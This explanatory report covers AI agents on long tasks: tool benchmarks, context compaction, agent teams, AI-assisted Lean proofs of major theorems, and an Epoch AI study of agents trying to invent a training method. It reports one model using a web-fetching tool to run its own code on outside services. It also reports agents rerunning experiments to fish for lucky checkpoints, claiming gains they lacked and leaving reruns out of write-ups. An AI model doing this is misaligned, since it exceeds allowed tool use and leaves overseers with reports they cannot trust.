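On this exam, "with tools" means web search, page fetching and code execution, so the gain could come from looking up facts or from running computations. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can let a model run code. Anthropic found that a model could send its own JavaScript to public web services that would run it, so the company restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

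None of these benchmarks lets testers lengthen a problem while keeping the rest of it the same, so the scores can't show whether the gap widens with length, as it did when Koplow and colleagues added terms to their hidden rule.

Some long tasks can only be done with tools. In OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, taking up to 500 actions per task. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available partial credit but met every requirement in only 41.7% of attempts.

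### How agents keep long work going

An agent reads far more than it writes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that in independent tests, where the average task took 44 minutes, the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about 103 read for each one written. Much of this reading is probably repetition, because the software normally resends the whole record to the model after each tool call. If each of 200 calls adds the same amount of text, the model reads about 100 times the length of the final record.

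Developers use compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter version, to keep the record from filling the context window. In the Humanity's Last Exam test of Mythos Preview, the software compacted the record every 50,000 tokens.

A model's score can depend heavily on how much of its earlier work the software keeps. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on an ARC benchmark, which measures abstract reasoning. The official test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting older actions, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. The testers made both changes together, so it is unclear which one helped more. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, by contrast, deleting old thinking did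 no obvious harm.

Files give agents a memory outside the context. A coding agent can reopen the code it has written, so it doesn't have to keep all the code in its context. Anthropic also tested teams of five agents, each with its own copy of the code. The agents exchanged messages and shared changes through Git, a standard program for tracking versions of files. In another arrangement, a lead agent started helpers that received only the instructions it wrote for them and returned a final message. This is much like the calls to fresh copies in the research on splitting work across contexts.

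The agents' task was to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and documentation. Each agent could use at most a million tokens, but a team could use more in total. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, but used more tokens. A lead agent with helpers achieved the highest final score.

The strongest models that combine reasoning with tools often work for close to 20 hours per task on FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 large engineering and research tasks. Fable 5.1 averaged a score of 0.57 out of 1, and 5% of its attempts failed outright.

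### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, or separate files. Assuming ten tokens per line, the whole library would fill a million-token context window about 170 times. But a module can use a theorem from another module without repeating its proof, so an agent writing one module needs only the statements of the theorems it uses.

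By the horizon formula, a system that wrote 17 million lines without checks would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of making no mistakes. A proof checker removes this requirement. Lean's kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if one doesn't. The model can then try again. If each module took ten attempts on average, the library would take about 1.75 million attempts, but the final version would contain no invalid steps.

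The kernel can't tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one mathematicians care about. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers settled this and other questions within a day:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.
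- Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof.
- Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the export. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

One independent checker in Sutherland's log processed the entire export in under 28 minutes. Finding a proof can take far more work than checking it, so trial and error against a checker is practical.

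However, the checker can reject a failed argument but cannot suggest one that would succeed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the discovery. Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one that offered a chance of combining two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion. Because a person and a model produced the proof together, it does not show what the model would have done alone.

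The proof came out without a paper explaining the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct and looked forward to explanations of its new ideas. Five days after the release, a 76,000-line version appeared, which also passed computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein. It is less than half a percent as long as the original, which has 17 million lines, so the original's length is a poor measure of how many steps the theorem requires.

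An earlier result shows a similar division of work. According to an August 2026 paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, its author, Claude (2026), produced the argument and verified it. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians, including Alpöge, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. The model spent most of its effort searching, and the roughly 650 ideas it produced in the first of two sessions all failed.

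### Fluid flow and Fermat's Last Theorem

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026, relied more on parallel work. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours, or up to 100 years of combined agent time, to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote its results fully in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on related problems, using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean-verified proofs of three results but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute makes it hard to judge how much of the central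 idea came from the agents.

In other cases, people clearly supplied the ideas. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians have known a proof since the 1990s, so the model mainly had to fill in its details in a form a computer can check. That is still demanding, but it is much closer to carrying out known ideas than finding a new proof would be.

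### Failing to rediscover a training method

Long runs with tools were not enough when the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and had to beat a strong existing method.

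On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it slowed training, and at similar training times the part that followed the rules achieved only 15%. It also seems to have been copied from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real gain, although the model claimed one.

Both agents reran nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by chance. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). If scores vary randomly around an average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

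Repeated attempts at a mathematical proof do no harm when a proof checker tests them, because an invalid proof fails every time. But when the measurement of success is noisy, more attempts produce more false successes, and someone has to notice that the agent has selected the best results.

Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. These models knew what to build but struggled to make it work, so missing ideas were not the only problem. Getting a training method to work involves many judgements about settings and noisy results that no program can check exactly.

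The study compares a few agents with one successful paper, which stands out from many human attempts that achieved less. But the company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it ran autonomous research agents without internet access. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, though newer models differed clearly in how well they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results.
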